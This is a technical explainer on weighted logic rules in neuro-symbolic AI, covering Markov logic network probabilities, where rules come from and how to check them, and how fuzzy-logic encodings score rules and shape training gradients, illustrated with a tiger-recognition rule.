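# Weighted Logic Rules as Readable Constraints on Neural Networks, and How Far They Can Be Checked

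## What a weighted logic rule says about a neural prediction

A weighted logic rule is an if-then statement in formal logic with a number that sets how strongly it counts. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic, use these rules to give written knowledge to a network that would otherwise learn only from examples. This network, called the perception network, takes in raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and outputs scores for the properties and labels that appear in the rules. The rules can shape its training, and people can later use them to explain or check a prediction.

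Weighted logic rules are appealing because people can read them. A zoologist can object to a rule about tigers without knowing anything about the underlying network. It is less clear what a readable rule lets a reader conclude about a given prediction, especially whether a network that satisfies its rules is accurate, has learned the right concepts, or can handle a class that was absent from its training data.

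### One image and one rule

Take a single photograph, image 7, and this rule:

catlike(x) ∧ tawny(x) ∧ striped(x) ⇒ tiger(x)

∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if … then", so the rule means "anything catlike, tawny and striped is a tiger". *A Neural-symbolic Framework under Statistical Relational Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its system with rules for leopards and zebras, then adds this one for tigers.

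Catlike, tawny, striped and tiger are concepts, which here are properties that the perception network must predict to be true or false. In other rules, a concept can be a relation between two things, such as "next to". Tiger is also the label that the user wants. The letter x is a variable that stands for anything in the collection, and logicians call a rule with such variables a first-order rule. Substituting image 7 for x is called grounding. It produces a copy of the rule that applies only to image 7, which is also called a grounding, and four ground atoms: catlike(image 7), tawny(image 7), striped(image 7) and tiger(image 7). Each ground atom is either true or false.

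With two images, the one written rule has two groundings and eight ground atoms. These counts grow much faster for rules about relations between objects. *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies such a rule to scanned documents: if pieces of text a and b share a block, and b and c share a block, then a and c must too. For a page with 512 pieces of text, this rule has about 262,000 ground atoms and 134 million groundings.

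The rule has four atoms, the three conditions and tiger. Each can be true or false, which gives sixteen combinations, called possible worlds. Only the world where all three conditions are true and tiger is false breaks the rule. Of the fifteen that satisfy it, fourteen do so because at least one condition is false, whatever the value of tiger. Setting each atom by a coin toss would therefore satisfy the rule fifteen times in sixteen on average, so a high rate of obedience reported by a developer is best judged against that baseline.

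### From rules to probabilities

In ordinary logic a rule is absolute, and few interesting absolute rules are true. A ginger tabby is catlike, tawny and striped. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, dealt with this by softening the rules, so that a world that breaks one becomes less probable without becoming impossible. A Markov logic network is a set of first-order rules, each with a weight. Together with a list of things to talk about, it gives every possible world a probability:

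P(world) = exp( Σ weight × number of true groundings ) / Z

The sum is over the rules, and a true grounding is a copy of the rule that the world satisfies. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

If the tiger rule has a weight of 1.5, each of the fifteen worlds that satisfy it scores e^1.5, about 4.48, and the one world that breaks it scores e^0, or 1. The scores sum to Z = 15 × 4.48 + 1, or about 68.2. Without the rule, every world would have probability 1/16, or 0.0625. The rule lowers the probability of the world that breaks it to about 0.015 and raises that of each other world slightly, to 0.066.

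Now suppose the three conditions hold and no other rule applies. Two worlds remain, one with a tiger and one without, and their scores stand at 4.48 to 1. The probability of tiger is e^1.5/(1 + e^1.5), about 0.82. Other weights give other answers:

| Rule weight | Probability of the world that breaks the rule | Probability of tiger when all three conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.50 |
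| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 |

Richardson and Domingos describe a rule's weight as the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities) between a world where the rule holds and one where it fails, other things being equal. On that reading, a weight of 1.5 means "82 per cent sure". But they add that other things usually cannot stay equal once several rules mention the same atoms. Suppose a second rule, collared(x) ⇒ ¬tiger(x), where ¬ means "not", has weight 2, and the animal in image 7 plainly wears a collar. Calling it a tiger now satisfies the rule with weight 1.5 but breaks the one with weight 2, so the probability of tiger falls to 0.38, even though the first rule's weight has not changed.

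The same arithmetic lets a Markov logic network handle contradictory rules. *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) describes the network as resolving contradictions by weighing the evidence on both sides. Richardson and Domingos already needed this in their early experiments. They asked four members of their university department to write down rules about the department, such as "students are not professors" and "each student has at most one advisor". The merged set of 96 rules was inconsistent, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from an inconsistent set.

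A weight can also be infinite. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) defines rules with finite weights as soft constraints and rules with infinite weights as hard ones. If the tiger rule is hard, the world that violates it has probability zero, the other fifteen are equally likely, and tiger is certain whenever the three conditions hold. When a hard rule wrongly excludes a valid answer, a predictor that builds the rule into its output cannot give that answer any probability, a danger that *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) raises about rules that language models write. Such a system could never describe a ginger tabby correctly, however clear the photograph. With a weight of 1.5, the rule penalizes the correct description by only a factor of 4.48, which good evidence from the pixels can outweigh.

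### What the perception network adds

So far nothing in the calculation depends on the photograph. The original Markov logic experiments did not need one, because the facts came from a database that Richardson and Domingos had assembled largely from the department's web pages. A neural system has to get its evidence from raw input. Xu and colleagues write the combination compactly, by adding a second sum inside the exponential:

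P(world, given the image) ∝ exp( Σ network's score for each atom's value + Σ weight × number of true groundings )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a new Z turns the results into probabilities. The network scores each atom separately, and the rules make the atoms depend on one another.

When the three conditions are certain, the rule weight adds to the network's log odds for tiger. If the network alone gave tiger a probability of 0.30, the rule raises it to 0.66. A probability of 0.05 rises only to 0.19.

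When the network is also unsure of a rule's conditions, applying the rule can lower their scores. Suppose the network gives "catlike" and "tawny" scores near 1, but "striped" only 0.40 and "tiger" only 0.10. Applying the rule with weight 1.5 raises "tiger" slightly, from 0.10 to 0.14, and lowers "striped" from 0.40 to 0.17. If the photograph does show a tiger, the scores are now more consistent with the rule, but the score for "striped" is less accurate. An implication doesn't specify which side to revise. That depends on the network's initial scores, which in this case led mainly to a lower score for "striped". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) studies the extreme form of this in training, where a network satisfies a rule by learning never to predict that its condition holds.

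The weights can come from a person or from data. In joint learning, training adjusts the network's internal parameters and the rule weights together, so each affects the other. In *Relational Neural Machines*, Marra, Diligenti and colleagues (2020) describe a system that learns to detect objects in photographs while also learning how much each rule matters. They expect a formula that puts antelopes and lions in the same picture to earn a higher weight than one that pairs polar bears with lions, since polar bears and lions are unlikely to occur together in the data. They contrast this with Logic Tensor Networks, a system that turns rules into fuzzy truth degrees (values between 0 and 1) and needs someone to set each rule's strength in advance. A learned weight depends on the training pictures and what the network detects in them as well as on the rule, so a high weight is weak evidence that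 the rule is true of animals in general.

### Constraints and definitions

The same logic rule can act as a constraint on neural predictions or as a definition of one of them. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* with an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A developer can train separate predictors for burglary, earthquake and alarm, and add a penalty during training whenever their outputs disagree with the rule. The rule is then a constraint, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that the predictions will obey it. Alternatively, the developer can leave out the alarm predictor and have the system compute "alarm" from the other two predictions. The rule is then a definition, and every prediction obeys it by construction.

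A network trained under the constraint has four outputs, and for image 7 it can still score catlike, tawny and striped high and tiger low. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) explains that when a rule enters only through the training penalty, the system makes later predictions from the network's probabilities alone. The survey counts this as a loss of control and interpretability, which developers often accept because such systems run faster and handle larger problems. If the rule is a definition instead, editing it after training changes the predictions.

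Treating a rule as a definition changes its meaning and can exclude valid cases. As a constraint, the tiger rule requires any animal that meets its conditions to be a tiger, but it doesn't require every tiger to meet them. A white tiger is not tawny, so calling it a tiger doesn't violate the rule. If the rule is a definition, only animals that meet the conditions count as tigers, so the white tiger is excluded until somebody writes a second rule for it.

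Some constraints remain in use after training. LogicMP adds a layer on top of the network that uses the weighted rules to revise the network's scores each time the system makes a prediction. The rules therefore directly influence the answer, but because their weights are finite, the answer can still violate them. Readers learn very little from being told that a system "uses" a rule unless they also know where the system applies it.

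### Four questions about the same rule

If a system labels image 7 "tiger" and shows the tiger rule beside the label, a user might draw several conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence.

It is easiest to check whether the predictions obey the rules, since this only takes counting. *ROAD-R* (2022) supplies driving video with 243 rules over 41 labels, such as the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The rules allow about five million label combinations out of some two trillion. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) reports that six models, state of the art at the time and trained on the data alone, broke the rules in more than 90 per cent of their predictions. Obeying the rules on this dataset is hard, whereas predictions made by coin toss nearly always satisfy the tiger rule. Even on ROAD-R, a prediction can obey every rule and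 still describe the wrong scene.

The concepts in a rule may also not match their names. In a database, "advised by" means what the people who filled it in meant, but a network's "striped" output means whatever training made it respond to. The three conditions of the tiger rule are logically interchangeable, so a network whose "striped" output responded to tawny fur and whose "tawny" output responded to stripes would obey the rule in exactly the same cases as one whose outputs matched their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The car can stop correctly every time even if its "red light" output also responds to pedestrians.

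When the displayed rule is a definition, it produces the prediction, because the system reaches its answer through the rule. In the system of Yu and colleagues, when the class was present in training, the network first predicts the label, and the system then searches for rules that match the label and scores them. The displayed rule therefore did not produce the label directly, though it may have helped shape the network during training and may fit image 7 well.

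A rule can also be applied to classes that were absent from training. Yu and colleagues train a network on pictures that include no tigers, and a person supplies the tiger rule afterwards. The network detects whether a new image is catlike, tawny and striped, and the label follows by logic. This works only if the rule is right and a "striped" output learned from zebras also responds to a tiger's stripes. A concept that did no harm in training can fail when a new rule uses it. In Marconato and colleagues' example, a car registers pedestrians as red lights. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian on the street, it will drive on even when there is one.

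## Writing the rules and deciding how strict each should be

Experts can write the rules a network trains on, a program can build them from existing annotations, a language model can translate them from plain English, or a learning algorithm can extract them from data. The source affects what a rule is evidence of. Whatever the source, developers can catch many bad rules before training begins.

### Rules written by experts

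The rules in *ROAD-R* apply to 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which annotators had already drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of the 41 labels. These cover ten kinds of agent (such as "car"), nineteen actions and twelve locations. The researchers arrived at their 243 rules in three steps:

1. They drafted a set of rules by hand.
2. They removed any rule that the others entailed, meaning that every label combination that satisfied the others satisfied it too.
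3. They removed any rule that the human labels broke anywhere in the dataset.

They also checked for redundancy with a solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of formulas.

Most of the resulting rules (214 of 243) forbid a pair of labels on the same box, such as "car" and "bus". Another 27 are if-then rules, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

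The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians often don't. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the camera car and away from it at the same time. That rule is true, but some incorrect human labels broke it.

Some of the rules they kept are odd as statements about the world because they describe how annotators used the 41 labels, and people need the label definitions to read them correctly. One rule is "A cyclist cannot brake". The dataset's description of "brake" mentions lit brake lights, and evidently no annotator gave a cyclist that label. Another rule lists cyclists among the agents that can brake. The two rules are logically consistent, because together they mean that anything braking is one of the other vehicles on the list. A third rule forbids an agent to "move towards" and "move" at once, which makes sense only to a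 reader who knows that "move" here means moving across the flow of traffic.

### Rules built from annotations

Writing rules by hand is slow when there are thousands of relationships to cover. For two collections of photographs, Yu and colleagues instead built 1,642 rules from the files in which annotators had recorded how objects relate to one another. They combined the subjects, relations and objects in these files into rules such as:

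laptop(x) ∧ next to(x, y) ⇒ keyboard(y) ∨ mouse(y)

∨ means "or", so under this rule anything next to a laptop is a keyboard or a mouse. The rule reflects which objects annotators labelled beside laptops in one set of photographs. No one who knows about laptops would assert it, because a coffee cup beside a laptop breaks it.

New photographs will contain other combinations. In one of the two collections, 1,877 relationships in the test images never occur in the training images. Some of these relationships can break rules based only on the training images, but basing the rules on the test images too would pass information about the test answers into training.

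For animals and birds, the same researchers used tables of class attributes. One table gives 85 attribute values for each of 50 animal classes, and the other gives 312 for each of 200 bird classes. Each rule has attributes as its condition and a class as its conclusion. These tables are closer to real knowledge, but they list the attributes of a known class, while the rules infer the class from its attributes. For example, a table lists tigers as striped, tawny and catlike. The rule classifies anything striped, tawny and catlike as a tiger, which is correct only if no other class fits the same description. Adding one class to the table can therefore make an existing rule false.

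Yu and colleagues also use rules for adding handwritten digits, and these rules are true by arithmetic. They look just like the laptop rule, so a reader can't tell from a rule's form whether it states a fact or a coincidence.

### Rules translated by language models

Many organisations already have their requirements in plain English. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tests whether language models can turn such text into logic for users without an expert to do it. The researchers gave 18 tasks to 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The tasks included sudoku, severity codes for chest X-rays and the rules of *ROAD-R*. Each prompt described the constraint and listed every variable with its meaning, so the tasks did not include choosing which concepts to use. The models wrote their answers in one of five formats, from raw solver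 input to Python code.

To score a formula, the researchers counted the label combinations it allowed and compared them with those that an expert's formula allowed. Precision is the share of the generated formula's combinations that the expert formula also allows. Recall is the share of the expert formula's combinations that the generated one allows. The F1 score combines the two, and 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for four of the models, given detailed descriptions:

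| Model | Average F1 over all prompts and formats | Average syntax error rate | F1 with the best prompt and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| gemma4-31b | 0.71 | 3.9% | 0.99 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.37 | 30.6% | 0.65 |
| gemma3-27b | 0.04 | 55.6% | 0.14 |

The last column somewhat overstates the models' performance, since the researchers picked each model's best setting on the same 18 tasks. But they tested no closed models, which may do better.

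Syntax errors are easy to catch because the formula fails to parse or the code fails to run. The system sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction. The error rates include only the errors that remained after any correction.

A formula that parses but has the wrong meaning produces no error message. The researchers found these errors by comparing each formula with the expert's, which a user without an expert can't do. A solver can still find some of the worst errors. In a follow-up experiment with three models, three formulas were unsatisfiable, so no combination of labels could obey them. Two more left out variables that the task needed. One of these, a formula for binary addition, omitted 4 of the 13 variables.

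Detailed descriptions produced much better formulas than short ones. From detailed descriptions, gpt-oss-120b in its best setting matched the expert formula exactly on 16 of the 18 tasks. From shorter ones, it produced 16 usable formulas, of which 9 matched. The short description for one image task calls a cat "an animal with hair", which also fits the dogs, horses and deer in the same task. The detailed version adds that a cat, in this scheme, has no horns or snout. For *ROAD-R*, the short description led to a formula that allowed about 77 times as many label combinations as the expert rules. The detailed description avoids this by stating most of the forbidden pairs, but writing it takes much of the work an expert would do to write the rules.

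Formulas that were too strict were particularly harmful. One task asks whether two images share a pattern of shapes or colours. From the short description, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula that allowed only 2 per cent of the valid combinations. A predictor trained with it had an F1 score of about 0.45, against 0.81 with the expert formula, even though all of its predictions satisfied the expert's rules. Formulas that were too loose did little harm. On the task with the cats, two other models wrote formulas that allowed about 19 times too many combinations, but their predictors' performance dropped no more than that of predictors with exactly correct formulas.

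### Rules learned from data

Inductive logic programming, a field that dates from 1991, searches for rules that derive every positive example from known facts and none of the negative ones. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images that have no labels for the objects in them. The system groups similar objects into clusters, trains a network on these clusters and converts the network's weights into rules. A condition enters a rule if its weight exceeds a threshold, so the readable rule approximates what the network computes.

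If the data define no relations, the learned rules contain unnamed placeholders, such as p(X, Y). The researchers infer what a placeholder means from the images that X and Y stand for, and a language model puts this into words. The name is therefore a guess made after the rule has been learned. If all the examples show a red circle beside a blue square, "different colour" and "different shape" fit equally well, but a reader would expect only "different shape" to hold for a red circle beside a red square.

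*Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) learns rules together with the network. Each rule selects some true-or-false variables and sets a minimum and maximum for how many can be true. In sudoku, a rule might select the nine variables for "this cell of the top row contains a 5" and set both limits to one, so that 5 appears exactly once in the row. A solver can use this rule directly, but a person has to work out that the nine variables make up a row. An ordinary sudoku needs 324 such rules, which a person would write as four sentences.

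Learning can also produce useless rules, such as "at least zero of these are true", or many copies of the same rule. Li and colleagues counter this with a training loss that favours tight limits and a penalty that keeps each rule near its own starting point.

### Checking each rule before training

Rules from any of these sources can go through the same checks:

1. Ask a solver whether any combination of labels satisfies all the rules that are meant to be hard. Then repeat the question with each label in turn set to true, because a consistent set of rules can still make one label impossible.
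2. Check each rule for redundancy by replacing it with its negation and keeping the others. If the solver finds no solution, the others already entail the rule.
3. Count the labelled examples that break the rule, and look at them.
4. Count the examples in which the rule's condition holds, since only these could have broken it.
5. Make the rule hard, make it soft with a learned weight, rewrite it or discard it.

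Redundancy matters more for weighted rules than for hard ones, because weights add up, while a redundant hard rule changes nothing. Two copies of the tiger rule, each with weight 1.5, act like one rule with weight 3. When all three conditions hold, the second copy raises the probability of tiger from 0.82 to 0.95.

Redundant rules are best deleted last, after the checks against data. *ROAD-R* deletes them earlier, which can lose a good rule. Suppose a draft has a rule that nothing can move both towards the camera car and away from it, and a second rule that applies this only to cars. Step 2 deletes the second rule because the first entails it. If some pedestrians have wrong labels, step 3 then deletes the first rule too, which leaves no rule for cars even though their labels were correct.

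Here is an example of the data checks, with invented counts for 10,000 labelled photographs of single animals:

| Rule | Photographs where the condition holds | Violations | What the violations show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra(x) ⇒ ¬tiger(x) | 300 | 2 | Two zebras wrongly labelled as tigers too | Correct the labels, make the rule hard |
| catlike(x) ∧ tawny(x) ∧ striped(x) ⇒ tiger(x) | 200 | 12 | Eight ginger tabbies, and four tigers without a tiger label | Correct the labels, make the rule soft |
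| striped(x) ⇒ zebra(x) | 620 | 320 | Tigers, tabbies and other striped animals | Rewrite or discard |
| okapi(x) ⇒ striped(x) | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Ask an expert |

Only 200 of the 10,000 photographs could have broken the tiger rule, and 12 of them did, so its violation rate is 6 per cent rather than 0.12 per cent. Correcting the four wrong labels leaves 192 cases where the rule holds and 8 where it fails. The log odds, ln(192/8) or about 3.2, are a reasonable starting weight. Training may well change it, because the network's own score for "tiger" will reflect some of the same evidence.

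The photographs contain no evidence about the okapi rule, and even a few cases without a violation would prove little. After five such cases, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. These limits assume that the cases are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are not, so thousands of boxes from 22 videos are weaker evidence than the same number of independent boxes.

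### Exceptions and labelling errors

Developers can deal with the ginger tabbies by giving the tiger rule a finite weight or by naming the exception. Adding "and is not a house cat" to the condition leaves 192 invented cases with no violations, so the rule could become hard. But the network must then also recognise house cats, and whenever it mistakes a tiger for one, the rule no longer applies. A weight needs no new concept, but it penalises the correct description of every tabby, including the obvious ones. Naming the exception makes sense if there are only a few kinds of exception and the network can recognise them reliably, and otherwise a weight is better.

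A weight is a poor way to express a norm. If "pedestrians should cross at crossings" were written as a soft rule, it would lower the score for a pedestrian who crosses anywhere else, and a self-driving car especially needs to detect that pedestrian.

Filtering rules by labels, as the *ROAD-R* team did, treats every violation as a fault in the rule. In the invented example, their third step, applied to the raw counts, would discard the zebra rule because of two bad labels and keep only the okapi rule, which has no evidence behind it. They dropped the rule about moving towards and away to keep the rules consistent with the data and to stay compatible with the original dataset. As a result, the wrong labels remain, a network can learn to reproduce them, and no rule flags a prediction that a car is both approaching and receding. They could instead have used the violations as a list of boxes to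 re-examine. They note that writing rules can help prevent annotation errors.

They also filtered the rules against the labels of the entire dataset, including the test set. The rules therefore can't contradict a correct answer in the test, but they might on new streets. Developers who want a fair test should choose their rules using only the training labels.

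## Turning a rule into a score that a network can be trained on

Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, which determines the direction of each step. A rule can affect these steps only if its contribution to the loss changes when the network's output scores change slightly.

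True-or-false logic doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the perception network gives image 7 the scores catlike 0.9, tawny 0.8, striped 0.7 and tiger 0.4, and any score above 0.5 counts as true. The three conditions are true and tiger is false, so the prediction breaks the tiger rule. Raising the tiger score to 0.45 would bring the prediction closer to satisfying the rule, but the rule's value would still be 0. With the other scores fixed, that value is 0 for every tiger score up to 0.5 and 1 for every score above it. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the rule gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the score.

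Developers therefore replace the true-or-false value with one that changes gradually. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, call this approach soft encoding. It lets training find a compromise when the rules contradict the data, but they warn that the resulting network often doesn't encode the rules exactly. Several such replacements exist, and they give image 7 widely different scores.

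### Four scores for one prediction

Fuzzy logic gives every ground atom a truth degree from 0 to 1, which here is the network's score, and computes the truth degree of a rule from those of its atoms. The three most common fuzzy logics all treat "not a" as 1 − a, but they have different formulas for "and" and "if … then":

| Logic | a ∧ b | a ⇒ b | Three conditions together | Tiger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
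| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Product | a × b | 1 − a × (1 − b) | 0.504 | 0.70 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Łukasiewicz logic adds up how far each condition falls short of 1, here 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and subtracts the total from 1, so the three conditions together score 0.4. In this logic, an implication is fully true if its conclusion is at least as true as its condition, and this rule qualifies because "tiger" also scores 0.4. Product logic multiplies the three scores to get 0.504, and the rule's truth degree is 1 − 0.504 × 0.6, or 0.70. Gödel logic uses only the lowest of the three scores, 0.7. Since "tiger" scores lower than that, the rule is only as true as "tiger", at 0.4.

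Naming the logic does not always determine the formula for an implication. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes two standard ways to build one in each logic. The first is to define "if a then b" as "not a, or b". The second is to take the largest value that can be combined with a by "and" without the result exceeding b. In Łukasiewicz logic, both give the same formula. In product logic, the first gives the 0.70 in the table, while the second divides the conclusion by the condition whenever the conclusion is lower, which gives 0.4/0.504, or 0.79. In Gödel logic, the first gives max(1 − a, b) and the second gives the formula in the table, though both equal 0.4 for image 7.

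Probabilistic soft logic, a system of weighted rules over truth degrees, uses the Łukasiewicz formulas but measures the violation:

hinge loss = max(0, condition − conclusion)

This loss is 1 minus the Łukasiewicz truth degree, so for image 7 it is 0. If "tiger" fell to 0.3, the loss would be 0.1. Its graph is flat up to a corner and then rises in a straight line, like an opened hinge. This simple shape makes it practical to search for the best truth degrees of many atoms at once.

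Semantic loss treats each score as the probability that an atom is true and assumes that the atoms are independent. It adds up the probabilities of all the possible worlds of ordinary logic that satisfy the rule, then takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Only one of the tiger rule's sixteen worlds breaks it, and that world has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.30. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.70, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36.

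This probability equals the product truth degree because each atom appears only once in the rule. The two differ when atoms repeat, as "tiger" does if we add the rule that collared animals are not tigers. If "collared" has a score of 0.9, the new rule alone holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.64. Product logic multiplies the two rules' truth degrees and gets 0.45. The true probability that both hold is 0.34, because a higher "tiger" score raises the probability of one rule and lowers that of the other. Takemura and Inoue describe semantic loss as a fuzzy relaxation, whereas van Krieken and colleagues class it as a probabilistic logic. Either description works for the tiger rule alone, but only the probabilistic one gives 0.34 for the pair.

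The computation needed for the exact probability can grow exponentially with the number of groundings. Product logic avoids this growth, but its independence assumption can make training miss the best solution. In tests by Derkinderen and colleagues on adding handwritten numbers, this happened in two of ten runs at two of the problem sizes.

### Truth degrees and broken rules

The same prediction satisfies the same rule to degree 1.00, 0.79, 0.70 or 0.40, depending on the formula used to score it. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported truth degree without knowing which logic it is based on.

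A perfect truth degree also doesn't guarantee that the final prediction obeys the rule. Image 7 has a Łukasiewicz degree of 1.00, yet thresholding its scores at 0.5 labels it catlike, tawny and striped but not a tiger. In a more extreme case, all three conditions score 0.6 and "tiger" scores 0. The conditions' shortfalls from 1 add up to 1.2, so together they have degree 0 and the rule is fully true. The problem is worse for long rules, since even ten conditions that each score 0.9 have a combined degree of 0.

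With the product formula in the table, a very high or very low truth degree shows whether a thresholded prediction obeys the tiger rule. The prediction breaks the rule only if each of the three conditions scores above 0.5 and "tiger" scores no more than 0.5, which puts the truth degree below 1 − 0.5³ × 0.5, or about 0.94. A prediction with a higher degree therefore obeys the rule, and one with a degree below 0.5 breaks it. A prediction with a degree between the two limits could do either.

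Gödel logic matches the thresholded prediction exactly if the implication is max(1 − a, b), because minimum, maximum and 1 − a give the same result whether the scores are thresholded before or after the operation, except for scores of exactly 0.5. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) likewise describes Gödel logic as closer to classical logic than the alternatives. The other Gödel implication does not always match the thresholded prediction. If the condition scores 0.3 and the conclusion 0.2, it gives the rule a degree of 0.2, even though the thresholded prediction obeys the rule because its condition is false.

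### Combining the images

The tiger rule applies to every image, so a system also needs a formula to express "for all". Logic Tensor Networks, a general scheme, represent each object as a list of numbers and each concept as a trainable function from such lists to a truth degree. Fuzzy operators combine these degrees into one for each grounding of a rule, and another formula combines the groundings' degrees into one for the whole rule. Training searches for the parameters that make the whole set of rules as true as possible.

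Under the strict reading of "for all", a rule's truth value is the minimum across its groundings. Donadello and Serafini (2019), in *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation*, object that a single dog riding a horse in a circus would then falsify the rule that dogs do not ride. Logic Tensor Networks tolerate such exceptions by taking a mean instead, but a mean can also hide a rule's complete failure.

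Suppose that a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 20 tigers, and that the network recognises their fur and shape but never calls them tigers. The tiger rule has degree 0.1 for these 20 photographs and degree 1 for the other 980, where its conditions are false:

| Formula for "for all" | Truth degree of the rule |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz, max(0, sum − 999) | 0 |
| Product | 0.00000000000000000001 |
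| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.85 |
| 1 − root-mean-square shortfall | 0.87 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.98 |

The rule fails in all 20 photographs where its conditions hold, but the ordinary mean over all the photographs is 0.98. The harmonic mean and the root-mean-square formula give more weight to low degrees, but their results still look acceptable. Averaging over only those 20 photographs would give 0.1.

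The choice also affects whether rules help in training. Donadello and Serafini trained Logic Tensor Networks to name the relation between two objects in a photograph, with and without rules such as "a dress cannot drive". They tested the networks on combinations absent from the training images and measured the percentage of annotated relations that appeared among the top 100 predictions. When they combined the examples and rules by taking the minimum, adding the rules barely changed the result, from 69.9 to 69.8 per cent. With the harmonic mean, the rules raised it from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent.

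### Where the gradient vanishes

A formula can give a sensible truth degree and still be hard to train on. The gradient shows which scores training would change and how strongly. Here is how fast the tiger rule's truth degree rises or falls with each score for image 7:

| Logic | Catlike | Tawny | Striped | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.34 | −0.38 | −0.43 | +0.50 |
| Gödel | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
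| Łukasiewicz, if "tiger" is just above 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz, if "tiger" is 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In Łukasiewicz logic, the gradient is zero whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the condition. Training on this rule would raise "tiger" from 0.3 and lower the other scores, but it would stop once the conclusion was as true as the condition, even if "tiger" was still below 0.5. The gradient of the hinge loss becomes zero at the same point. The gradient for the conditions is also zero when the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to more than 1.

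With Gödel logic, training changes only one score at a time. Under the formula max(1 − a, b), it raises "tiger" for image 7, because 0.4 is more than 1 − 0.7. If "tiger" had been 0.2, training would have lowered "striped" instead. A tiny change in the scores can therefore switch training from raising one score to lowering the other. *Logic of Hypotheses* notes that training can get stuck in poor solutions, and describes adding random noise to the parameters as a remedy.

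Product logic changes all four scores at once and lowers those of the conditions. Its gradient for "tiger" equals the combined degree of the conditions, so it is close to zero if any of them is. Semantic loss changes the scores in the same directions but divides each gradient by the probability that the rule holds, so badly broken rules produce larger gradients. The alternative product implication, which divides the conclusion by the condition, can produce gradients that are too large. In an example by van Krieken and colleagues, a network scores an object 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". The gradient for "black" is then 10, although the object is probably not a raven.

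The formula for "for all" also affects the gradient. The minimum gives a gradient only to the least satisfied grounding, which may be a genuine exception such as the ginger tabby. The Łukasiewicz version has a nonzero gradient only if the average degree of truth exceeds (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of groundings. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this holds for only 1 in n! possible inputs, which is 1 in 120 for five groundings and practically never for a thousand. An ordinary mean gives every grounding the same small gradient.

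Multiplying a thousand degrees produces a number too small for a computer to store, so developers add up their logarithms instead. The gradient for each grounding is then 1 divided by its degree. In the example with 20 missed tigers, the gradient for each of those photographs is ten times as large as for a photograph that satisfies the rule.

### Comparing the logics in training

Takemura and Inoue compared the three logics in 2026 on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The network was trained to recognise the individual digits using these sums and the rules of addition. It recognised 82.9 per cent of digits with Gödel logic, 87.5 per cent with Łukasiewicz and 91.7 per cent with product. A mathematically identical version of product logic that used logarithms reached 90.5 per cent. A gap of about one point is therefore weak evidence that one logic is better than another,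 but the gap between Gödel and product is 8.8 points.

A newer comparison, by Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, finds the same winner on rules about time, such as "if A occurs, B must eventually follow". They showed a network sequences of images with a single yes-or-no label for each sequence, which recorded whether it obeyed the rules. The network never saw a label for an individual image. As they added rules, the number of image classes grew:

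| Logic | Image accuracy, 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes | Sequence accuracy, 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 64.0% | 49.2% | 37.6% | 87.7% |
| Gödel | 99.9% | 62.2% | 32.1% | 19.9% | 86.2% |

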